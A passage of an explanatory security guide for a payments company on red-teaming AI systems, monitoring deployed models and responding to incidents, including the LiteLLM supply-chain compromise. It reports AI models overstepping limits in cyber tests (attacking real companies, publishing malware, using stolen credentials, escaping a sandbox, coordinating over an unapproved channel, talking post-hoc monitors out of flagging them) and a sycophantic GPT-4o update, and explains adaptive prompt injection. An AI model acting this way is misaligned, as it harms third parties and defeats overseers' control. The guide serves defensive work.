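| The assistant's tools can reach an internal server | Compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039) | Infrastructure | The tester reads a file that customers should never see |

The poisoning case needs its own training run, and the company should delete the resulting model afterwards. The company can't learn from either guide which cases matter most. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately make no recommendations on how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. For a payments company, the refund and evasion cases probably matter most.

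### What 300 failed attempts prove

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve a defined harmful result. Suppose testers try 300 times to get an undeserved refund and fail every time. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives a 95 percent upper bound on p:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

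p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent

If the true success rate were above this bound, a test of this size would have produced at least one success more than 95 percent of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same bound and is easier to remember.

If one request in 10,000 is hostile, the assistant's million daily requests include 100 hostile ones. If each has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds on a given day is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. The company could therefore pass a test of 300 attempts and still lose money to an undeserved refund on most days.

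| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 hostile requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1.0% |

An automated tool can make thirty thousand attempts, which would be tedious by hand. If some attempts succeed, the company should report the upper bound along with the measured rate. For example, three successes in 300 attempts give a measured rate of 1 percent and an upper bound of about 2.6 percent.

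These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, have the same chance of success, and resemble what attackers will send. Sending one prompt 300 times mostly measures how well that prompt works, and if the server's answers are fully deterministic, it counts as a single attempt. The fraud classifier normally gives identical payments identical scores, so its testers have to vary the payments. For the assistant, the company could write 60 different attacks and try each one five times. If the five tries nearly always agree, the test provides about as much information as 60 independent attempts, and the upper bound on the success rate after no successes is about 5 percent instead of 1 percent.

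### Attackers who adapt

Real attackers also violate the independence assumption, because they read each refusal and change the next attempt. Their chance of success can rise, so a run of early failures is weak evidence about later attempts. Once an attack works, they can repeat or share it, and the success rate may jump from below 1 percent to nearly 100 percent for that attack.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed collections of known attacks or automated attacks that weren't designed for the defence. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. They conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust, and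 that testers can only try as hard as possible to break it and report that they failed.

Studies from 2026 also found that adaptive attacks succeed far more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that stop most fixed attacks let through up to 50 percent of adaptive ones. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI browsing agents with hostile instructions taken mostly from real websites. The unchanged instructions redirected the agents on only a few percent of tasks, but when the instructions were automatically revised based on each agent's responses, the average success rate was 78.79 percent. Chen and colleagues also found that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, yet obeyed the same injection while doing a task. The company therefore has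 to test the assistant while it is doing tasks, because recognising an injection when asked doesn't show that it will resist one.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested recent models against a group of 16 cooperating AI agents. The agents had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and the models ran without the external defences that Google normally adds. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attack in 87 scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 66 after all 320. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each withstood it in only one scenario. A company whose assistant is built on an open-weight model therefore has good reason to limit what the assistant can do instead of relying on its refusals.

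These figures are rates per scenario, not per attempt. Gemini 4 Argon failed in 34 percent of scenarios, but each scenario allowed hundreds of attempts. If the attackers used every allowed attempt in the scenarios where they failed, they had about one success for every 700 to 900 attempts. A supplier could then truthfully advertise an attack success rate of roughly 0.1 percent for the same model. For any reported rate, the company should ask how many attempts the attackers were allowed.

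The experiment also measured how much attackers learn from earlier successes. Against an older model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker started with no prepared strategies and did not succeed within 150 attempts in 35 of 100 scenarios. When it could save what had worked and reuse it in later scenarios, it failed in 5.

The result of a penetration test depends on the attacker as well as the defender. Three weaker Gemini models failed to break Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts in any of the 100 scenarios, so a company that tested with one of them would have seen a perfect score. A test report therefore goes out of date as attacking models improve, even if the company changes nothing.

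A low success rate can also come from a poor attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that one fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3 percent of the time with no added defence, so any filter placed in front of that model would appear to work. *RAISED* (2026) describes an adaptive attack tool that never succeeded even once against most of the defended models, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper warns against treating this as evidence of robustness. The company should first run each attack on a version without the defence, because an attack that fails there too cannot show whether the defence works.

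Checks in application code outside the model have held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an adaptive attacker, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Application code that checked the answers before delivery prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks. The attacker was trying to extract secrets from the model's instructions, and code can detect a known secret much more easily than bad advice. For the assistant, the equivalent is a refund service that checks entitlement itself, whatever the model requests.

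### Who should do the testing

| Testers | Coverage | Cost | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal staff | Know the system and can test every week, but share the builders' blind spots | Salaries and training | Written authorisation from the company |
| Hired testers | Bring experience from other systems, but only for a few weeks | A fee for each test | A contract that lists permitted systems and methods |
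| Automated tools | Make thousands of repeatable attempts, but only of the kinds their attacking model can devise | Computing time, licences and staff to check results | None of their own, so whoever runs them needs authorisation |
| Bug bounty | Attracts many people with different ideas, but leaves dull areas untested | Rewards, plus staff to sort reports | The published rules, which may be vague |

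Human testers have been better than automated tools at finding unusual attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that people collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69 percent. But more than 500 people took part in their competition, so a company can't expect the same from two consultants.

Automated attackers have since improved. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1 percent of the time on attacks from a public competition, and Kurakin and colleagues suggest on this basis that human red teaming may be close to its limit against the best models. However, people wrote those attacks against earlier models. Skilled people who adapted to the new models might do much better, so the result isn't a good reason to drop human testers.

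The company could start with automated tests at every release and hire specialists once or twice a year. A bounty makes sense later, when staff can handle the reports and have already fixed the easy problems. Otherwise the company will pay outsiders to find problems that a cheap tool would have found.

Legal protection matters most for outsiders. In many countries, accessing a computer without permission is a crime even if the person means to help. Besides promising not to sue, the company should state in the bounty's rules which systems and methods it authorises and what testers should do with any customer data they find by accident. The company can't give permission on behalf of others, so if the assistant runs on a cloud provider's machines, the provider's testing rules also apply.

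### When models under test attacked real companies

In September 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The same outside partner had built all the tests, which were capture-the-flag exercises in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration.

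| Model | What it did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | It recognised that the company was real but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials stolen from one of them | The package stayed online for about an hour, until the repository's security systems removed it |
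| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application | It stopped once it concluded that the system was real |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic found the incident months later |

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models exploited basic weaknesses in the first three incidents, such as poor passwords and interfaces without a login. Nobody noticed these incidents at the time. Anthropic found them in July, when it searched about 141,000 old test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. The two affected organisations it had reached by then hadn't detected the intrusions. The search also missed some runs with internet access, and the fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August.

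Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which seemed to have believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation. It now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The misconfiguration made the intrusions possible, but a tester can't assume that a model will stay within the exercise on its own.

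Correct network settings may not be enough either. The OpenAI models behind the July intrusion at Hugging Face first escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, describes how several agents coordinated the attack over multiple days through an unapproved message board.

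### Isolating the test environment

The payments company doesn't train models to break into computers, but it may well hire testers who use such models. Its own assistant could also do damage in a test if its tools were connected to real refunds or real customers' e-mail addresses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for organisations that run cyber tests, and most of them suit the company too:

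- Block internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the attacking model's own service, and the keys for that service should stay outside the test environment.
- Check the isolation before every test, since a setting that was right last month may have changed. For powerful agents, have a model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access.
- Make sure each task has a solution within the scope. Agents that can't reach their target tend to look for another way, as two of the Claude models did.
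- State the permitted targets and actions in the prompt, and phrase limits as instructions. "Do not access the internet" still applies if the network is open by mistake, whereas "you have no internet access" becomes false and may lead a model to treat real systems as simulated.
- Monitor the test live, and end it automatically if anything outside the scope happens.

The monitor should watch network traffic and tool calls as well as the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tested newer monitors that read this reasoning after a run, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's argument that everything was simulated. A log of connections to a public software repository would have been harder to dismiss as part of a simulation.

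Isolating a test makes it less realistic, so the company should copy the production setup as closely as it can. The test environment can use the same container images, weights, prompts and filters, but with invented customers and a refund tool that only writes to a log. Any fictional company in the exercise needs a name and web address that nobody else uses.

Just before the test begins, a reviewer should try to open an outside website from the test machine, log in to a production server with the test credentials, and trigger the emergency stop. The test should go ahead only if the first two attempts fail and the stop works.

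## Logging and detecting attacks on a deployed model

A penetration test lasts a few weeks, but the payments company's models answer requests all year. Ordinary server alarms go off when requests fail, answers slow down or a machine runs out of memory. A compromised model may set off none of these alarms, because it can return every answer on time and in the right format while approving a fraudster's payments.

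In an example from Microsoft, an AI e-mail agent asks an AI research agent to look something up. The research agent fetches a web page with hidden instructions and passes them to the e-mail agent, which then forwards confidential documents to strangers. The health metrics stay normal because no component has failed.

Automatic monitors also miss many accidental faults. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from 2020 to 2024. People, not monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in other cloud services. Of the severe incidents studied closely, 14.5 percent involved a service that ran without errors but gave bad answers or filtered them wrongly. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring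 may have improved since.

### What to log

Investigators can only reconstruct an attack from records that the company was already keeping.

| Record | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Model | Version and hash of the weights behind each answer |
| Configuration | Temperature, filters, software versions and type of server |
| Prompt template | Version and hash of the assistant's standing instructions |
| Retrieved documents | Source and hash of each document that the model received |
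| Tool calls | Tool, arguments, result, and the permissions in force |
| Inputs and outputs | Full text or a sample for the assistant; payment details, score and decision for the classifier |
| Registry changes | Who uploaded, deleted or relabelled a version, and when |
| Data changes | Who added, removed or relabelled training records, and when |

Each request needs one identifier that every system that handles it records, because the records of what happened are usually spread across different machines. Microsoft also recommends an identifier for the whole conversation, since an attack can build up over several messages that each look harmless. The model server's account should be able to add log entries but not change or delete them.

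A reviewer can pick one of the model's answers from last month at random and ask the team which weights, instructions, documents and tools produced it. Microsoft suggests that a system may not be ready for production if its team can't identify them.

### How long to keep the logs

Storing the logs is a small problem. If each request, with its answer and documents, takes 20 kilobytes, a million requests a day fill about 7.3 terabytes a year. Privacy is a bigger problem, because support conversations contain names, account numbers and details of disputes, and a large archive of them is itself worth stealing.

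Microsoft warns in its incident response guidance that minimal logging and short retention leave investigators with less evidence. It advises organisations to resolve the conflict between limiting logs and preserving evidence before an incident. PCI SSC, which sets security standards for the payment card industry, recommends logs that let an auditor examine an AI system's prompts and reasoning where possible. Its rules on protecting card data still apply to these systems, so companies should mask card numbers before logging conversations.

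A reasonable compromise is to keep different records for different periods. If the company deletes everything after 30 days, it can't investigate an attack that began six weeks ago. It could keep hashes, versions and registry changes for two years, since they contain little personal data. It could keep full conversations, encrypted, for 90 days, and log every time an employee opens one. After that, it could keep only reported conversations and a small random sample with personal details removed. These periods are illustrative, and the law may require others.

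A sample can't replace the full log during an investigation. If ten requests a day contain a backdoor's trigger, a 1 percent sample will miss all ten on about 90 percent of days.

### Telling drift, a fault and an attack apart

Chen and colleagues found that one symptom often has several possible causes. Gibberish, for example, can come from a worn-out GPU. The observations below help narrow down the cause of a rise in bad answers.

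| Observation | Drift | Software fault | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Usually gradual, or tied to an outside event such as a holiday | Sudden, often after a release or a change of settings | Any time, perhaps after a change that nobody approved |
| Requests affected | One type of customer, product or topic | One server type, region or software version | Requests that share a phrase, account or document |
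| Hashes and settings | Match the approved ones | Weights match, but software or settings may have changed | Differ if someone altered the live system; match if the attacker poisoned the training data |
| Same request on a clean server with the same weights | Still wrong | Usually correct | Correct if only the live server is compromised; wrong if the weights are |
| Who benefits | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | Often the same few accounts |

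No single row is conclusive, because different causes can leave the same traces. An insider could, for example, time a malicious change to coincide with a release. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of the Grok chatbot with altered standing instructions. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. In such cases, investigators need the record of who made the change and who approved it.

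Fraud also makes drift hard to distinguish from an attack, because fraudsters change their methods on purpose. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) defines concept drift as a change over time in the relationship between a model's inputs and the correct outcomes. If fraudsters learn to make their payments look like ordinary purchases, the inputs barely change, but more of the payments that look normal are fraudulent.

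The company may not discover fraudulent payments for weeks, because it has to wait for customers to dispute them. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested monitors that don't need to know which payments were fraudulent. On about 590,000 real transactions, they detected every artificial change that affected the inputs, but none that affected only the fraud labels. The monitors use only the inputs and the model's scores, so they could not have detected changes to the labels alone. A drift dashboard without alerts is therefore weak evidence that no new kinds of fraud have appeared. The company should have investigators check a random sample of approved payments each week instead of waiting for disputes.

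A drift alarm is weak evidence of an attack. *Online AutoML* (2026) describes poisoning experiments on models that monitor networks of connected devices. Few of the drift alarms coincided with poisoned data, and when the attacker flipped labels, there was no clear overlap.

### How many answers to grade

The most direct check is to grade a random sample of the assistant's answers. Suppose 2 percent are normally bad, and the company wants to detect a rise to 4 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise, which statisticians call 80 percent power. These choices give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the size of each sample:

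n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The company therefore needs about 1,140 graded answers from before the suspected change and as many from after it. At one minute per answer, grading the second sample takes 19 hours. If staff grade only 50 answers a day, grading takes 23 days, during which the assistant would give about 460,000 more bad answers than usual.

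| Rise in bad answers | Graded answers needed before, and again after |
|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | About 1,140 |
| 2% to 3% | About 3,800 |
| 2% to 2.5% | About 13,800 |

Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. With 52 independent weekly tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 93 percent, even if nothing changes. Solozobov points to newer statistical methods, which suit continuous monitoring better because they remain valid however often someone looks at the results.

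This check would almost never detect a backdoor with a rare trigger. If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger and the assistant always misbehaves in response, the share of bad answers rises from 2 percent to about 2.001 percent. A sample of 1,140 answers has about a 1.1 percent chance of including a triggered one, and a grader who saw it would probably count it as one more ordinary bad answer, in addition to the 23 or so expected. Detecting the rise would take about 3.2 billion graded answers from before the change and as many from after it, and each sample would require nearly nine years of traffic.

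Breaking the results down by group helps only if one of the groups happens to match the trigger. The company is more likely to detect the attack if it looks for the harm itself, for example by comparing every refund with what the customer was entitled to.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Even a leading AI developer can take weeks to notice that its models are giving worse answers. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced a decline in the company's Claude models to three infrastructure bugs, which were accidents rather than attacks.

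| Fault | Cause | Requests affected | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Began 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on TPU servers favoured tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Not published | Began 25 August; rolled back 2 September |
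| Dropped tokens | New code exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most likely next token | Not published | Began 25 or 26 August; rolled back 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault got worse after 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests sent more of them to the wrong servers. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others saw nothing unusual.

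The third, a compiler bug, was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem. Whether the bug then appeared depended on the batch size and even on whether debugging tools were on.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. Its benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups had all missed the problem. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so tests can miss the fault. Engineers also had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes, and when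 complaints jumped on 29 August, they didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs.

The payments company would struggle to detect a fault like the first one by grading a sample of all its answers. Even if every misrouted answer were bad, the rate of bad answers would rise only from 2 to about 2.8 percent, and detecting that takes around 6,000 graded answers from before the fault and another 6,000 from after it. Grading 50 answers from each type of server would expose the problem at once, which is a good reason to log the server type. An attacker who altered a similar share of answers might also go unnoticed for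 weeks. Checking the weights' hash would probably not have helped Anthropic, because all three faults were outside the weights. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

In 2026, users again noticed a decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three product changes in March and April: a lower default level of reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write shorter answers. A broader set of tests eventually measured a 3 percent drop from that instruction. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo independently audited 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Detailed logs of a model's actions can therefore reveal a change that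 a benchmark misses.

### Checks that don't depend on answer quality

**Comparing hashes.** The model server should already check the weights against the registry's signed hashes when it loads them. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a language model on computers around the world, every machine that generated answers ran a similar check after each download and discarded any file that didn't match. But a check at start-up can't catch later changes. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) warns that another program in the same group of containers could alter the files after the check, and leaves repeated checking to future work. The company can hash the files again every hour from a separate account, though this won't detect changes to the weights in memory.

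*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses protected hardware to sign a statement that links each answer to the model's hash, the input and the system prompt. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, points out that the software that loads a model can change while the model file stays identical, and presents a tool that compares both with a saved record.

**Fixed test prompts.** The company can run the fraud classifier on the same 1,000 invented payments every hour. Within one weekly version, the scores should match those recorded at release, so any difference needs an explanation. The assistant is harder to check this way because its answers can vary even when nothing has changed.

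Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues detect changes in a model by measuring the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. They send the letter "x" many times, average the logarithm of each token's probability, and compare the averages from two periods. They then shuffle the measurements between the periods to see how often chance alone produces as large a gap. On small open-weight models, the method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for the two older methods they tested.

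The team also monitored 189 public model endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them, and the method can't distinguish a new GPU from a malicious edit. Unlike the team, the company can compare each alarm with its own record of approved changes.

The method might reveal that someone had fine-tuned a backdoor into the live assistant, even if the test prompt doesn't contain the backdoor's trigger, because fine-tuning usually changes a model's probabilities on unrelated prompts too. The team didn't test this. The method is less reliable for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes.

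For services that don't reveal probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts on which two or more next tokens are tied for most likely, so that a small change in the model affects which one appears. Test prompts should also look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest provider could recognise unusual ones and send only those to the genuine model (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025). An intruder who controls the company's server could do the same.

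**Unusual access.** Microsoft recommends recording normal levels of tool calls, document retrieval and token use, and raising an alert when they change markedly. The model's operator should also raise an alert when an account first downloads the weights, when someone moves the "production" label outside a scheduled release, or when a server stops sending logs.

A language model can help staff read these logs. PCI SSC considers this an acceptable use but warns that, in the worst case, the model keeps reporting that everything is fine when it isn't. The company can test for this each month by planting a few harmless but suspicious-looking entries and checking whether they appear in the model's summaries.

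## Containing an incident and restoring a trustworthy model

When an alarm turns out to be a real attack, the payments company has to stop the harm and restore the service, even though it may not know which version of the model is clean.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's general phases of incident response. The 2012 edition had four: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Containment stops an incident from spreading, and eradication removes whatever the attacker left behind. The new edition divides the same work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Recovery used to take a day or two but now often takes weeks or months, so teams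 should share lessons as they learn them instead of waiting until the end.

The new edition leaves out detailed technical steps because they change too often and vary too much between organisations, so the company has to work out its own steps for its models.

### Where an ordinary response plan falls short

An ordinary incident response plan names an owner for each server, but a model may have no clear owner. At the payments company, a data scientist trains the fraud classifier, an infrastructure engineer runs its servers, and the fraud team relies on its scores. If an incident handler finds an unknown version in production overnight, those three may all feel they lack the authority to switch it off. The handler also needs to know what the payment system does when the classifier stops returning scores. If the system approves every payment, switching off the model could cost more than the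 attack.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes a sample division of duties in which an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, a machine-learning engineer does it, legal staff advise, and communications staff are informed. Nelson and colleagues note that senior leaders may keep the authority to shut down critical services. The company's leaders should therefore decide in advance what the commander may do without calling them. It seems reasonable to let the commander, or a deputy with the same authority, go as far as replacing the classifier with an earlier version or a set of rules.

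Backups are another weak point. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking them for signs of compromise and file corruption before restoring them, but a poisoned classifier would pass both checks, just as it passes a signature check. To judge whether the classifier is safe, the company has to know what was in the training data when the model was trained on it.

The Coalition's framework doesn't fully solve this problem. It recommends rolling a compromised model back to a secure version, which assumes someone knows which version is secure. Its sample playbook for detecting poisoned training data ends after the dataset is scanned and a person confirms the poisoning. A company that adopted it would still need steps for finding the affected models and replacing them.

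Retraining can also destroy evidence. The weekly job may overwrite last week's dataset, and an investigator who corrects a fraud label in the live database erases the label the model learned from. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies, including of the weights, before containment. That order makes sense when copying takes a few minutes, but not while an intruder is using a stolen password. If the company already saves every dataset and model version, it only needs to copy the state of the running servers.

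### First steps in five kinds of incident

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), written for security staff who don't know generative AI well, lists signs that help identify the type of incident. For example, a change in behaviour after retraining on new data suggests poisoning, and a wrong hash suggests that someone altered the file. The guide lists a wrong hash as a sign of both AI and conventional attacks, so the security and machine-learning teams should investigate it together.

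The table applies NIST's phases and the Coalition's AI-specific steps to the payments company.

| Incident | First action | Evidence to keep | Repair | Test before return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Revoke them, starting with any that can publish models or read other secrets | Access logs and a list of everything the account changed | Issue short-lived replacements from a clean machine, and review every model released since the theft | The old credentials fail, and each live model matches a trusted record or a fresh rebuild |
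| Replaced model file | Stop serving it and load the last version with the right hash and signer | The altered file, the server's disk and memory, and the registry log | Close the route by which the attacker wrote the file, and rebuild the server | The loaded weights have the right hash, and the server refuses a deliberately altered file |
| Poisoned data | Pause scheduled training and switch to a version from before the first bad record | Each dataset as the training run read it, the history of the labels, and all suspect versions | Remove the bad records and retrain from scratch | The trigger fails on varied payments, and missed fraud is normal on labels that investigators have checked |
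| Stolen weights | Cut off the account and network route that the thief used | Download and network logs, and the hash of the stolen version | Close the route, and replace the model if the copy helps attackers | The route is closed, and attacks developed on the old version fail on the new one |
| Harmful behaviour found by users | Turn off the affected function or restrict it with a filter | Original conversations, with the versions, settings and documents behind them | Roll back, then correct the training, prompt or documents | Repeated replays of the reported conversations, and a review by people |

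Stolen weights are the hardest to deal with because the company can't get them back. Someone who has the classifier can try millions of invented payments offline until one passes, and the attempts won't appear in the company's logs. Retraining may not help much, because a new version trained on nearly the same data may make similar mistakes. The company can measure this by finding fraudulent payments that pass the stolen version and counting how many also pass its replacement.

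Restoring the assistant's weights may not be enough, because an attacker's instructions could still be in a reference document or a saved conversation, where the restored model would read them again. The Coalition's framework therefore recommends quarantining suspect data sources, clearing a model's stored memory and disabling an agent's tools, depending on how the system works.

### How a security scanner led to the LiteLLM compromise

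In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the model gateway program, on PyPI.

The attack began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner that many projects run automatically when they build software. According to the security firm Akamai, someone stole an access token by exploiting a misconfigured Trivy workflow. Three weeks later, on 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used that token to point 76 of the 77 version tags of a Trivy build component to malicious code. Projects that ran the component exposed their own credentials.

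LiteLLM was one of them. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind it, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how this happened. All steps of LiteLLM's build process shared one environment, which contained long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The process also didn't pin Trivy's version. When the compromised scanner ran, it could read these passwords, which only the publishing step needed. The attackers then uploaded their own packages directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process.

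Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The security firm Integrity360 puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. The table combines Integrity360's times for the earlier events with times calculated from PyPI's intervals, assuming that PyPI counted from the first upload.

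| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | Attackers upload version 1.82.8 |
| 11:19 | LiteLLM's 40 minutes would end here |
| 11:48 | Researchers at the company FutureSearch discover the malware |
| About 11:58 | PyPI receives the first report |
| 12:44 | Attackers disrupt the public discussion of the problem |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the packages |
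| By 16:00 | PyPI and LiteLLM have deleted them |

The 40-minute figure is almost certainly wrong, because it would mean the packages disappeared half an hour before anyone is known to have discovered the malware. PyPI's figure is the most reliable, since PyPI received the reports and imposed the quarantine. Its interval for the first report also fits well with FutureSearch's discovery ten minutes earlier.

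Anyone checking whether they installed the malware can use the user-contributed scripts on LiteLLM's page, which search build logs for the two versions. By default, the scripts stop at 12:44, so a company that changed only the date would miss about the last 27 minutes before the quarantine. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in total, and at the average rate about 21,000 of them would fall within that gap. LiteLLM's written advice is safer because it covers installations up to 16:00.

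### Why removing LiteLLM was not enough

Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes what the malware did:

1. It collected passwords, cloud credentials, SSH keys and other secrets from the machine.
2. It encrypted them and sent them to an address that looked like LiteLLM's.
3. It installed a background service outside the LiteLLM package.
4. The service contacted the attackers for further programs to run.
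5. If it found a usable Kubernetes credential, it could start containers with high privileges elsewhere in the cluster.

Version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM ran the malicious code when an application loaded the gateway module. Version 1.82.8 ran it whenever Python started, even if no application used LiteLLM. As a result, the malware kept starting copies of itself until it crashed a machine at FutureSearch, which led to its discovery.

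Uninstalling LiteLLM would leave the background service running, and the attackers would still have the stolen credentials. LiteLLM therefore tells affected users to replace every secret on the machine, look for the malicious startup file, and search old build and deployment logs. Those logs can show whether a machine ran the malware before it was upgraded to a clean version. Datadog also recommends rebuilding critical systems from trusted images and reviewing anything recently published from an exposed environment.

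The payments company has to include models in that review. Suppose a training machine installed version 1.82.8 at 11:30 and held a credential that could write to the registry. The company would have to check every model that entered the registry after 11:30, even those with valid signatures, because the attackers might have used the signing account too. It can check the fraud classifier by repeating the training run on clean machines and comparing the hashes.

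LiteLLM's team likewise compared its own last 20 PyPI releases with the source code and found no signs of tampering, and an outside firm reviewed the result. The team resumed releases on 30 March, six days after the attack. Dholakia and Jaff report that the team replaced its credentials and began to separate tests, security scans and publishing into isolated environments. It also began moving to short-lived publishing credentials and signed releases.

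Users could have protected themselves by pinning LiteLLM to a specific version. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. It also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore recent releases. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM versions and the malicious versions of another package, telnyx, which were available later that week for three hours and 42 minutes. A cooldown also delays security fixes, so the company needs a way to exempt them.

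The attackers also interfered with the response. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that hundreds of bots flooded the public GitHub discussion and that someone using the owner's account closed it as "not planned". The payments company should therefore be able to coordinate its response without relying on accounts an intruder may control.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

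In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, although nobody had attacked the model. The update had made it sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

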